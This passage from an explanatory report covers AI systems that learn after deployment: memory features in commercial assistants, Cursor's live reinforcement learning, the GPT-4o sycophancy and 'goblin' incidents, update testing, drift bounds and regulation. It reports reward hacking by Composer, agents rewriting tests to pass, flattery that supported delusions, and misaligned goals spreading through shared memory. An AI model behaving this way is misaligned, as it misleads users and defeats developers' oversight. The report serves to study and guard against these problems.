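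The first is uncontrolled generalisation. Before release, a developer can remove training material that encourages bad behaviour. After release, a system learns from whatever its job rewards. The essay compares this with people who become less honest about their time when paid by the hour, or more manipulative after years in sales. Emergent misalignment gives some support to the idea that a narrow lesson can spread. So does another result from Liang and colleagues, who found that when users asked agents to prioritise speed on one task, 77% to 99% of the resulting notes, depending on the model, recorded speed as a lasting goal.

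But an agent that writes down a goal does not necessarily come to value it, and would no longer have the goal without the note. According to the essay, the danger is also much smaller if updates are readable and cannot take a system far from its tested version. The essay expresses the hope that training in good character will become harder to override, and suggests that developers could repeat some of it while the system is in use.

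The second route is reflection that reorganises an agent's values. The agent might notice that two of its goals conflict, for example when honesty would upset a user it wants to help, and rank one above the other. It might also come to see its values as cases of a single simpler principle, as some people with ordinary moral views do when they become utilitarians. With lasting memory, it could save its conclusions and build on them.

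The essay acknowledges that other researchers disagree with its view that reflection would lead to this. An agent can think about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and developers may train agents not to question their instructions. Reflection could also improve an agent's values. The main examples of such reorganisation are human philosophers, and none of the experiments described here showed it in a language model.

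The third route is spread through shared memory. If many copies of a model use the same notes or receive the same weight updates, a goal that arises in one copy could reach the others. The essay draws on Alex Mallen's argument that goals involving long-term influence are especially likely to spread because they give a model a reason to shape its successors. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) showed that memory can carry a harmful goal to an agent that did not start with it. The researchers deliberately instructed the first agent to be misaligned, so their result does not show whether such a goal would arise in ordinary use.

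Storing lessons as text has mixed effects on this third risk. People and monitoring software can read text, which makes a harmful goal easier to notice. But text is easy to copy, so an agent that keeps everything it has learned in files could pass it all to another agent without access to any weights.

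## What deployed systems retain and how often they are updated

In commercial products, most learning from use is stored as text. A chat assistant keeps facts about its user, a coding agent keeps files about a project, and the weights stay the same until the company releases a new model. The clearest exception is the code editor company Cursor, which has trained its own model on users' reactions, updating the weights as often as every five hours.

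### Chat assistants

ChatGPT's memory started in April 2024 as a list of facts. ChatGPT usually added a fact only after a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and many facts later went out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a replacement that the company began releasing in June 2026. A background process that had supplemented the list since April 2025 now writes the memory itself, drawing on many conversations. It also revises the memory as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

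Pacchiardi and colleagues define the state as changing after an input, an output and any feedback. ChatGPT's state can also change while nobody is using it. A user who asks the same question twice, a week apart, may get different answers despite saying nothing in between.

Users can review a summary of this memory, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the summary may omit details and that the list of sources under an answer may not include everything that shaped the answer. To delete information completely, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where the information first came up, and any file or connected app that also contains it. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes future references less likely. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Even a single remaining copy matters because a model may recover the deleted information from it.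 In the experiment by Saleh and colleagues, models recovered a deleted code from leftover summaries.

In August 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude stores memories. Claude now saves short files on separate topics during a conversation, and users can read, edit or delete each one, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. The earlier version summarised conversations every 24 hours and dropped material from the summary when the user deleted the conversation it came from. The separate files are easier to inspect than one long summary, but according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memories now remain after the user deletes the conversation and must be deleted separately.

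Companies that use Claude have limited control over individual members' memories. An account owner can erase everyone's memories by switching the feature off, but can see one member's memories only through a data export and cannot edit them directly. The audit log records when an owner switches memory on or off, but not when a member changes an entry. An investigator could therefore find out what the memory contains today but be unable to tell from the log what it contained last month.

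Google's Gemini also has a memory summary that eligible users can review and change. Under the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google stores chats for 18 months by default, and users can change this to three months, 36 months or no limit. Human reviewers read some of the chats, and Google keeps those for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

None of these assistants shares one user's personal memory with another. But Google uses chats to improve its models unless the user turns off a setting, and OpenAI may do the same with chats and remembered information from personal accounts. A conversation can therefore change one person's assistant quickly and the weights that everyone uses more slowly. Deleting a memory reverses the change to that person's assistant, but it cannot change weights already trained.

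### Coding agents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, starts each session with a fresh context and then loads two sets of files. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes these as CLAUDE.md files, which people write, and "auto memory", which the agent writes. The agent's notes might record how to build the program or how it solved an earlier bug. The agent loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index file, whichever is shorter, at the start of each session and opens more detailed notes when it needs them.

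The agent's notes stay on one computer, where the user can read and edit them as plain text. A project's CLAUDE.md file usually reaches the whole team through source control, the system programmers use to share and track changes to code. If one user corrects the agent and asks it to add the lesson to CLAUDE.md, that correction can change how the agent works for colleagues.

Both kinds of file enter the context as text, so the agent may not follow them. Anthropic advises users who need to block an action to write a hook, a command that the software runs at a fixed point regardless of the model's output. A line in a memory file that forbids deleting a database is much weaker protection than a permission setting that prevents it.

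OpenAI's Codex has a similar arrangement. OpenAI's *Customization* lists project instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, memories of earlier work, and skills. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder with an instruction file and optional scripts. Someone who reads only the instruction file may therefore miss part of what the skill does.

Codex's memories are off by default. Once a user turns them on, the software waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, then writes summaries and supporting evidence to files on the user's computer. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a setting that keeps conversations out of memory if the agent searched the web or used certain outside tools. This blocks one way that text from a third-party website could become a lasting memory.

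GitHub's Copilot stores facts about a repository (a project's collection of code) and shares them with everyone who uses Copilot Memory there. In an example from GitHub, one Copilot agent discovers how a project handles database connections, and a separate code-review tool later uses that fact to spot inconsistencies. A programmer may therefore see Copilot apply something it learned in a colleague's session. Copilot also stores each user's preferences but does not share them with other users. The message that asks permission to store a memory now states which kind it will be, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026).

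Copilot creates shared facts only from the activity of people who can change the code. Each fact cites the code that supports it, and Copilot checks the citation against the current code before using the fact. It deletes any memory that goes unused for 28 days. These rules should remove many stale entries, but Copilot checks only whether a fact agrees with the code, not whether the code is right. A fact about a test could pass this check even if an agent had rewritten the test to expect a faulty result, as agents did in the experiments by Liang and colleagues.

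### New weights every five hours

Cursor's coding model, Composer, learns from live use by reinforcement learning. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Software collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version and turns users' responses into rewards.
2. Training calculates a change to all the weights.
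3. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, the new version goes to users.

Developers usually train coding models in simulated projects, but users are harder to simulate than computers. Live training avoids this problem by using interactions with real users. Because the time between updates is short, most of the data comes from the version being trained rather than from an older one that behaved differently.

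When Cursor compared versions on live users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. An earlier Cursor model, Tab, which suggests edits as a programmer types, had an even shorter cycle. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

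Composer also learned to exploit mistakes in its rewards. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model made a broken tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. Cursor responded by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. It would have made far fewer edits if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

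Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users object when a model does not help them. This is plausible for broken tool calls but less convincing for the clarifying questions, since each one could look sensible to the user who received it. The problem showed up in the overall rate of edits, which only Cursor could see.

At one version every five hours, Composer could change 33 times in a week. Each version's weights stay fixed while it runs, so it does not learn during a conversation. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count new versions from a developer as continual learning, but Composer is a borderline case. Cursor's engineers design the rewards and tests, but what the model learns comes from its own use, and the cycle repeats without a separate decision to begin a new model. Published accounts leave it unclear whether later versions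 of Composer still learn this way. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the publicly available weights of another model, Kimi 2.5, using reinforcement learning in a simulated setting.

News from October to 5 December 2026 shows no sign of a released frontier model whose weights update while people use it. Research is moving in that direction. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) reports experiments in which a model edits its own weights and repairs a damaged copy of itself.

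### What each product keeps

The table treats stored text as part of the system, so behaviour can change even when the weights do not.

| Product | What persists | Who can read or delete it | Do users share it? | Is behaviour fixed between model releases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved memories, past chats and a memory that software revises in the background | The user, though the visible summary is incomplete | No, but chats from personal accounts may help train later models | No, memory can change even between chats |
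| Claude | Topic files and past chats | The user; a company's owners can export or erase memories | No | No, memory changes during chats |
| Gemini | Saved information, a memory summary and past chats | The user; human reviewers also read some chats | No, but chats may help train later models | No, saved information and past chats can affect answers |
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md files and the agent's own notes | Anyone with access to the files | Project files yes, the agent's notes no | No, either can change in any session |
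| Codex | AGENTS.md, skills and optional memories | Anyone with access to the files | Project files yes, memories no | No, files can change at any time |
| Copilot Memory | Facts about a repository and personal preferences | Repository owners for facts; users and company administrators for preferences | Facts yes, preferences no | No, entries appear, and expire after 28 days without use |
| Composer, with live training | Weights | Cursor | Yes | Weights yes, but a release can come every five hours |

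### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The model praised users excessively, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this reward probably added to the flattery. OpenAI believed that the changes together had also weakened its main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

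OpenAI's standard tests looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. This is evidence against relying on live users to expose a bad reward, as Cursor hopes to do, because users who enjoy a fault can reinforce it through their feedback.

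The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of flattery, including support for delusions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours and ended about five days after the release began.

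OpenAI could restore the model's earlier behaviour because it still had the old weights, but the rollback could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. Chats and saved memories are stored separately from the weights, so the rollback would not by itself have removed any created while the update was live. OpenAI found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

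### How a model came to mention goblins

The second incident was less serious but took much longer to explain. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had noticed several mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team investigating the complaints to count those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that these increases did not look alarming at the time.

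Mentions of goblins became more common with GPT-5.4, and a new investigation found that most came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its rate per response was nearly 80 times the rate elsewhere. OpenAI then compared training answers to the same problems with and without goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers that mentioned them.

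That reward applied only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, but the habit spread to answers without those instructions. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. OpenAI thinks that reused training data strengthened the effect. A model rewarded for mentioning goblins mentions them more often, and some of its answers then become examples for further training. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and the investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

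OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after it first measured the problem. It also removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them when the model is used in Codex. The tendency remained in the weights, and OpenAI published a command that users could run to remove the instruction and let the model mention goblins again.

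No one restored an earlier model this time, and replacing the model did not help because the training process had caused the habit. The rewards and the reused answers could carry it from one set of weights to the next. The persistent state behind a habit like this includes the developer's training data, which users cannot inspect or delete.

### What users cannot tell from outside

In late April 2025, ChatGPT became more flattering, mainly because of a change to its weights that had nothing to do with any individual user. A regular user who noticed on 26 April that it agreed with everything she said might have concluded that it had learned her tastes from earlier chats, since ChatGPT already drew on past conversations. The model's name stayed the same while she might have seen less flattery by 28 April, because of a new system prompt, and less still by 30 April, because the old weights were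 back.

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admits that it included too little in its release notes about what had changed. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. When a company changes a model without announcing it, users may mistake the change for learning by the system. They may also mistake an effect of stored memory for a new release.

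In some products, users can narrow down the cause of a behaviour. ChatGPT now offers temporary chats without personal memories or custom instructions. If a behaviour disappears in these chats, across enough attempts to rule out chance, the user's stored information probably contributed to it. If it remains, the company may have changed the weights or the system prompt, or the behaviour may have been there all along. The user cannot tell which, because she cannot see the weights or most system prompts. Companies also test new versions on small groups of users, so two people who compare results on the same day may be using different models.

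In the goblin case, outsiders saw part of the system prompt because OpenAI published Codex files containing the instruction about goblins. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that OpenAI published the files before it explained the instruction. Readers could see that OpenAI was suppressing a habit, but they could not have traced it to the Nerdy reward without usage figures for the whole of ChatGPT and records from training.

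The public record of such incidents is also biased towards faults that people notice. Flattery and mentions of goblins are easy to spot in a single conversation. If an update made a model slightly less likely to check a payment before sending it, most users would see no difference, and the few who lost money might not connect the loss to the update.

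## Checking a system one update at a time

A developer can make a learning system easier to check by gathering its experience in batches and changing it only at set times. The system stays frozen between updates, so a test result describes the version people are using. Cursor updates its model's weights this way, on a five-hour cycle. The same approach can cover prompts and notes if the software holds back the system's writes to its own memory until the next update.

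### Why evaluations expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from January, describes what can happen without such pauses. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with attacks on software and writes secure code. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Six months later, the original results may be wrong in several ways:

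- CodeBot may know more about attacking software, because security researchers discussed vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons.
- It may refuse less often. Users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so training on user satisfaction teaches it to give way.
- It may behave more cautiously when questions look like a test, so that the tests no longer measure its ordinary behaviour.

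All of this can happen without anyone attacking the system. The example is invented, but self-training weakened refusals in experiments by Shao and colleagues, which supports the second possibility.

An evaluation can become outdated when any part of a system's state changes, including its stored text. Liang and colleagues found that an agent's own notes can make it act unsafely with no change to its weights. The essay understates this problem by applying its warning only to weights. It argues that a developer can delete a harmful document from a store, whereas removing a harmful pattern from weights is like brain surgery.

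Users can start asking a frozen system for something the tests never covered. The old test results may then be a poor guide to its answers.

### The update procedure

Suppose a company runs a customer service agent and updates it every night. A careful update has six steps:

1. Record the full state. This includes the weights, prompts, stored notes, tools, permissions and settings. A cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from the files, lets anyone check later that the files are the same.
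2. Hold new experience aside. Conversations, ratings and proposed notes go into a log that the running agent cannot read.
3. Build a candidate from a copy of the recorded state and the day's log.
4. Test the candidate on fixed cases, which every version faces, and on fresh cases, which no version has faced before.
5. Release the candidate to a small share of users while the rest keep the old version.
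6. Release it to everyone if the results are good. Otherwise, restore the old snapshot.

If a snapshot leaves out part of the state, restoring it can produce a system that nobody has tested. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback combined old weights with newer memories. Restoring a snapshot also doesn't undo actions in the outside world, such as a refund that the agent has already paid.

Setting experience aside makes the system slower to learn. If a customer corrects the agent in the morning, the agent can use the correction for the rest of that conversation, because it is in the context, but later customers get the old answer until the following day. Personal memories are harder to check this way, since an assistant with a million users has a million different states. A developer can't test them all, but could test a sample and restrict the kinds of notes the assistant may keep.

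Fixed cases show whether behaviour has changed, because the questions stay the same. But a developer who uses them hundreds of times will tend to keep whatever changes happen to score well on them, even without training on the answers. Fresh cases guard against this. The tests should also run on a disposable copy of the system, with their transcripts kept out of the log. Otherwise, as the essay warns, the system may learn to pass evaluations rather than to be safe.

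The developer has to test the exact candidate that users will get. Ye and colleagues found that agents with the same weights and tasks could end up behaving quite differently, so a second candidate built from the same log is not the same system as the first.

A small release can reveal faults that are too rare for tests to catch reliably. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 requests, 3,000 tests will miss it about 74% of the time. If the small release handles 100,000 requests, the fault will occur about ten times. Someone still has to recognise it as a fault, and users may not. For example, the users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release liked that version.

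How long to keep snapshots depends on how long faults take to find. OpenAI noticed the flattery within days but took about four months to find the goblins. At one update every five hours, a system goes through nearly 600 versions in four months. A model with 671 billion weights takes up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so a year of snapshots would need about 2.4 petabytes. A developer could save space by keeping every recent snapshot and only some of the older ones.

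The log also lets the developer undo the effects of a bad batch without losing all later learning, by going back to the last good snapshot and repeating the updates since then without that batch. This works less well if later batches contain conversations with the faulty version, just as the answers OpenAI reused for training contained goblins.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

If a system fails a fraction $p$ of the time, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure is

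$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 3{,}000$, this is about 5%. So a system that fails at least 0.1% of the time would pass all 3,000 tests at most about one time in 20. After 3,000 tests without a failure, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

At a failure rate of 0.1%, a service that handles a million requests a day would still fail 1,000 times a day. To show that a harm happens less than once in a million requests, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

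These figures assume that the tests resemble real use and are independent of each other. If a developer writes 300 scenarios and rewords each one ten times, and the system treats all ten versions alike, the 3,000 tests count as only 300. The limit on the failure rate is then about 1%, not 0.1%.

Frequent updates multiply the work. An update every five hours means 1,752 updates a year and, at 3,000 tests each, about 5.3 million tests. Software can easily run the required ten tests a minute. But if a person spent one minute reviewing each result, every update would take 50 hours of work, and ten people would have to review results around the clock to keep up.

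Frequent updates also produce many false alarms. If the tests wrongly flag 5% of harmless updates, the developer will get about 88 alarms a year, or one every four days, even if every update is harmless. Staff who investigate one false alarm after another may stop taking alarms seriously.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate may be optimistic. Suppose a developer rejects any candidate that fails a single test. A system that fails once in 10,000 requests has one-tenth the failure rate allowed by the 0.1% limit, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 3,000 tests. The false-alarm rate would stay within 5% only if harmless versions failed no more than about once in 58,000 requests. The developer could allow a few failures instead, but would then need more tests to support the same limit.

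The 95% confidence applies to each update separately. To be 95% confident that all 1,752 versions in a year were below the 0.1% limit, a developer would need about 10,500 clean tests per update, or 18 million a year. Statistical methods designed for a long series of tests can use the data more efficiently.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an unsafe update will pass. Suppose a candidate with a failure rate of 0.1% fails its tests, and the developer builds slightly different versions until one passes. If the changes do not make it any safer, each version has a 5% chance of passing a fresh set of tests, and the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 64%. The developer should therefore record every failed candidate and look for the cause of the failure before trying again.

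### How much a drift bound guarantees

One proposal in the essay is a drift bound. A deployed system would have to stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and going beyond it would trigger a new evaluation. The essay doesn't specify how to measure the distance. One candidate is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which self-distillation uses to compare a student with its teacher. For a prompt $x$ and possible responses $y$, it is

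$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old}) = \sum_y P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

A developer can estimate how much an update changed a system's responses, measured as the KL divergence of the new version from the old, by having the new version write many responses, calculating how probable each one is under both versions, and averaging the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old.

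Suppose the divergence over whole responses is at most 0.02. This sounds strict. Someone who saw a single response could guess which version wrote it at most 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. But rare failures can still become much more common. Let $q$ be the old failure rate and $p$ the new one. Sorting responses into failures and successes discards information, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot increase the divergence:

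$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \le 0.02$$

If $q$ is 0.1%, the largest $p$ that satisfies this is about 1.25%. The first term is then about 0.0316 and the second about −0.0114, for a total of about 0.02. A change that is nearly invisible in any one response can therefore make failures more than twelve times as common. To guarantee that the failure rate did not double, the developer would need a bound of about 0.0004, 50 times stricter.

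A bound on each token is looser than the same bound on a whole response, because the divergences of successive tokens add up. A bound of 0.02 per token would allow a total of 10 over a response of 500 tokens, and a total of 6.9 is enough to turn a failure rate of 0.1% into 100%.

Averaging over prompts can also hide a large change. An average divergence of 0.02 could come from 2 on one prompt in 100 and zero on the others. On that prompt, the failure rate could rise from 0.1% to about 39%. Developers should therefore measure dangerous requests separately from ordinary ones.

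Small updates also add up. The table shows the highest failure rate the bound allows if the developer compares each version only with the previous one.

| Updates since the tested snapshot | Highest failure rate allowed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.25% |
| 2 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 8.5% |
| 4 | 14.6% |
| 5 | 22% |

At one update every five hours, this would take 25 hours, and every step would be within the limit. This is a worst case because it assumes that each update moves the system as far towards failure as the limit allows. Many ordinary updates would partly cancel each other out. But a badly designed reward can push every update in the same direction, as when Composer learned to ask questions instead of making edits.

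If the developer compares every version with the tested snapshot instead, the limit stays at 1.25% no matter how many updates there are. Comparing with the previous version still helps to identify which update caused a change. But a system that keeps learning will eventually reach that limit, even if everything it learns is good. The developer then has to evaluate the current version in full before making it the new reference point. Otherwise, the small steps will start to add up again.

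### Logs, separation and internal checks

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also proposes update logs, a separation between stable and changeable parts of a system, and continuous certification, in which regulators would watch a system's behaviour in real time. It considers none of these fully developed. There is also little research on the problem. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers related to validating AI agents. Only 14 were mainly about validity over time, compared with 105 about behaviour, though these counts don't measure the quality of the work.

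Update logs already exist for text. Source control can show who changed a line in a project's instruction file and when, though not every product logs changes to memories. For weight updates, a developer can record the training data, the settings and the resulting weights. The developer can then use the log to repeat an update or leave out a batch, but nobody can tell what the model has learned by reading it.

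Many products separate new learning from the stable part of the system by keeping their weights fixed and storing new lessons as notes. Sparse memory fine-tuning does something similar within the weights. Neither method guarantees that behaviour stored in the stable part will stay the same, and in the *Cortex* experiments freezing old weights did not protect earlier edits. A safety rule is better protected outside the model, for example in a permission setting.

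The essay's most ambitious proposal, "differential interpretability", is to compare a model's internal mechanisms before and after an update. Interpretability research tries to find the internal signals, or features, that produce a given behaviour. If researchers knew which features make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check whether those features were still present after the update. The essay's analogy is checking that a car's brakes are still connected to its wheels.

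Such a check could take less work than testing behaviour, since a developer might examine 50 features rather than a huge number of possible prompts. The developer could run it after every batch of updates. It might also give an earlier warning if a mechanism weakens before the behaviour changes. Suppose a refusal feature used to respond to 95% of harmful requests and now responds to 60%, but the model still refuses 98% of them, so a behavioural test finds nothing wrong. Researchers could test whether the feature still matters by switching it off in both versions and seeing whether refusals fall by the same amount.

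These checks can mislead because an old mechanism can remain intact while a new one overrides it, and a feature can disappear because another has taken over its job. If the change is in an agent's notes, comparing the model's weights before and after won't reveal it, so the developer has to record the model's internal activity with the notes in its context. According to the essay, as of January 2026 there were methods for studying a fixed model, but no mature methods for following its mechanisms through learning.

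### Change control plans for medical devices

US law already has a version of the update procedure for medical devices. Normally, a manufacturer needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a device. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, added in December 2022, lets the manufacturer get a plan for changes approved in advance, then make those changes without asking again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final, nonbinding guidance on such plans for devices that use AI. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

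A plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, the methods the manufacturer will use to make and test them, and an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. In an earlier version of the guidance, from December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. All of them must keep the device within its intended use.

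The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, which it also calls "continuous learning". The FDA suggests that manufacturers set limits on what these updates can do. The plan should state how often updates will happen and whether they will apply to every device or differ between hospitals or patients.

Several recommendations address the statistical problems described above. Manufacturers should keep test data away from the people developing the model, and explain how they will avoid bias if they reuse the data. They should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and not make the change. It may test again only if it finds that the failure's cause had nothing to do with the plan. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has a plan to return devices to an earlier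 version.

The guidance gives the hypothetical example of software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's. If the original catches 92% of cases and the margin is two percentage points, every later version must catch at least 90%, allowing for statistical uncertainty, no matter how many updates came before it. This is a drift bound on performance, measured relative to the tested snapshot.

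In another version of the example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer must make a new submission before advertising this ability, because the plan contained no tests for predictions. A useful new ability can therefore take a device outside its plan, just as a loss of accuracy can.

The law also limits drift between products. Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorised. Without this rule, successive products could drift far from anything the FDA had reviewed.

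According to Healthcare Dive, an FDA official said in November 2024 that the agency had approved change control plans but had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device. At that time, manufacturers were using the plans for updates they controlled, not for devices that learned continuously. Regulators elsewhere may follow the same model. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* describes a document from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum on how regulators could adopt such plans.

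Generative AI is harder to check this way. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that a design change normally triggers new tests of a device already on sale, but the behaviour of generative AI may drift without any distinct change. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on the subject and invited comments. It suggests repeating standard tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for declining performance. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, though Lenz notes that it has been reluctant to do so in practice. The discussion paper is not guidance, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

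### The EU rule for systems that continue to learn

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software for selecting job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Read literally, this rule could require daily assessments for a system that learned every day.

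Article 43(4) prevents this for changes that the provider determined in advance. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the changes must have been "assessed at the moment of the conformity assessment". They can affect both the algorithm and its performance. The law still treats the product as a new system after any other change that might affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, or after a change of purpose.

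These duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply.

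Both the American and the European rules work best when a provider can describe the learning in advance. The provider of a recruitment system could plan to retrain it every month on new applications, with limits on its error rates for different groups. But the provider of a general-purpose agent could not list everything the agent might write in its notes after thousands of different tasks. Its plan would have to specify which kinds of notes the agent may keep, how far the agent's behaviour may move from the tested snapshot, and what happens when it reaches that limit. A coding assistant such as Composer would not normally need a plan under either set of rules, because it is not a medical device and writing code is not in itself a high-risk use.

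## Monitoring a system that changes during use

Testing one update at a time works only if each version stays the same long enough to be tested. An assistant that saves notes during every conversation changes too often for this, but a developer can still simulate such changes before release and watch for signs of trouble afterwards.

### Testing histories instead of versions

Pacchiardi and colleagues say developers should ideally test a system after every change, but they accept that this is impossible when it learns often and separately for each user. They propose studying trajectories instead. Each point on a trajectory is a profile of what the system can do and tends to do, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. The profile is far simpler than the system's full state, so two assistants could have the same profile even though only one has stored a customer's password.

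Before release, evaluators would put the system through long simulated histories. They could write the inputs themselves, use simulated users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose its own next task. At regular intervals they would pause learning, test the system, and then resume learning. Without the pause, the system would also learn from the tests, which are meant to measure only the effects of the simulated history.

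Suppose a developer simulates 500 histories of a tutoring assistant, each 100 sessions long, and asks 200 test questions after every ten sessions. This takes a million test answers and yields 5,000 measurements of the profile. The developer can then estimate, for instance, how often ordinary use turns the assistant into one that does pupils' homework for them.

The same records can train a forecasting monitor. Each training example pairs the system's state and the inputs that followed with the profile evaluators later measured. After release, the monitor might give one pupil's assistant a 30% chance of doing homework within 20 sessions. If its forecasts are well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 assistants with that forecast will do so. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect simulation to help most with accidental changes and forecasting to help most against attackers who steer a system.

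Al-Tawaha and colleagues used a simpler version of this method, testing snapshots of an agent's memory with questions that never entered that memory. For agents running on a user's own computer, they planted unique fake credentials and searched the agent's answers, files and tool logs for them, so nobody had to judge whether a leak had occurred. But the histories were fixed in advance, so the agent's behaviour could not affect what it encountered next.

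Forecasting has worked over much shorter periods. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) predicts whether an agent will break a safety rule within the next few steps of a single task. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool the agent has used, and whether the agent's actions can be undone. It combines these into five risk levels and estimates the chance of moving from each level to the others. In communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In technical tasks, the chance was below 5% from any level. On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs.

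These figures are less impressive than they look, because most of the monitor's accuracy may come from detecting the type of task. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with only six of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, whatever the agent did, would have caught 97% of the violations and falsely flagged 12% of the safe runs.

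### Small differences that grow

A forecasting monitor relies on similar systems with similar experiences continuing to behave similarly. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that learning systems may be chaotic, like the weather, in which case tiny differences grow until forecasts fail.

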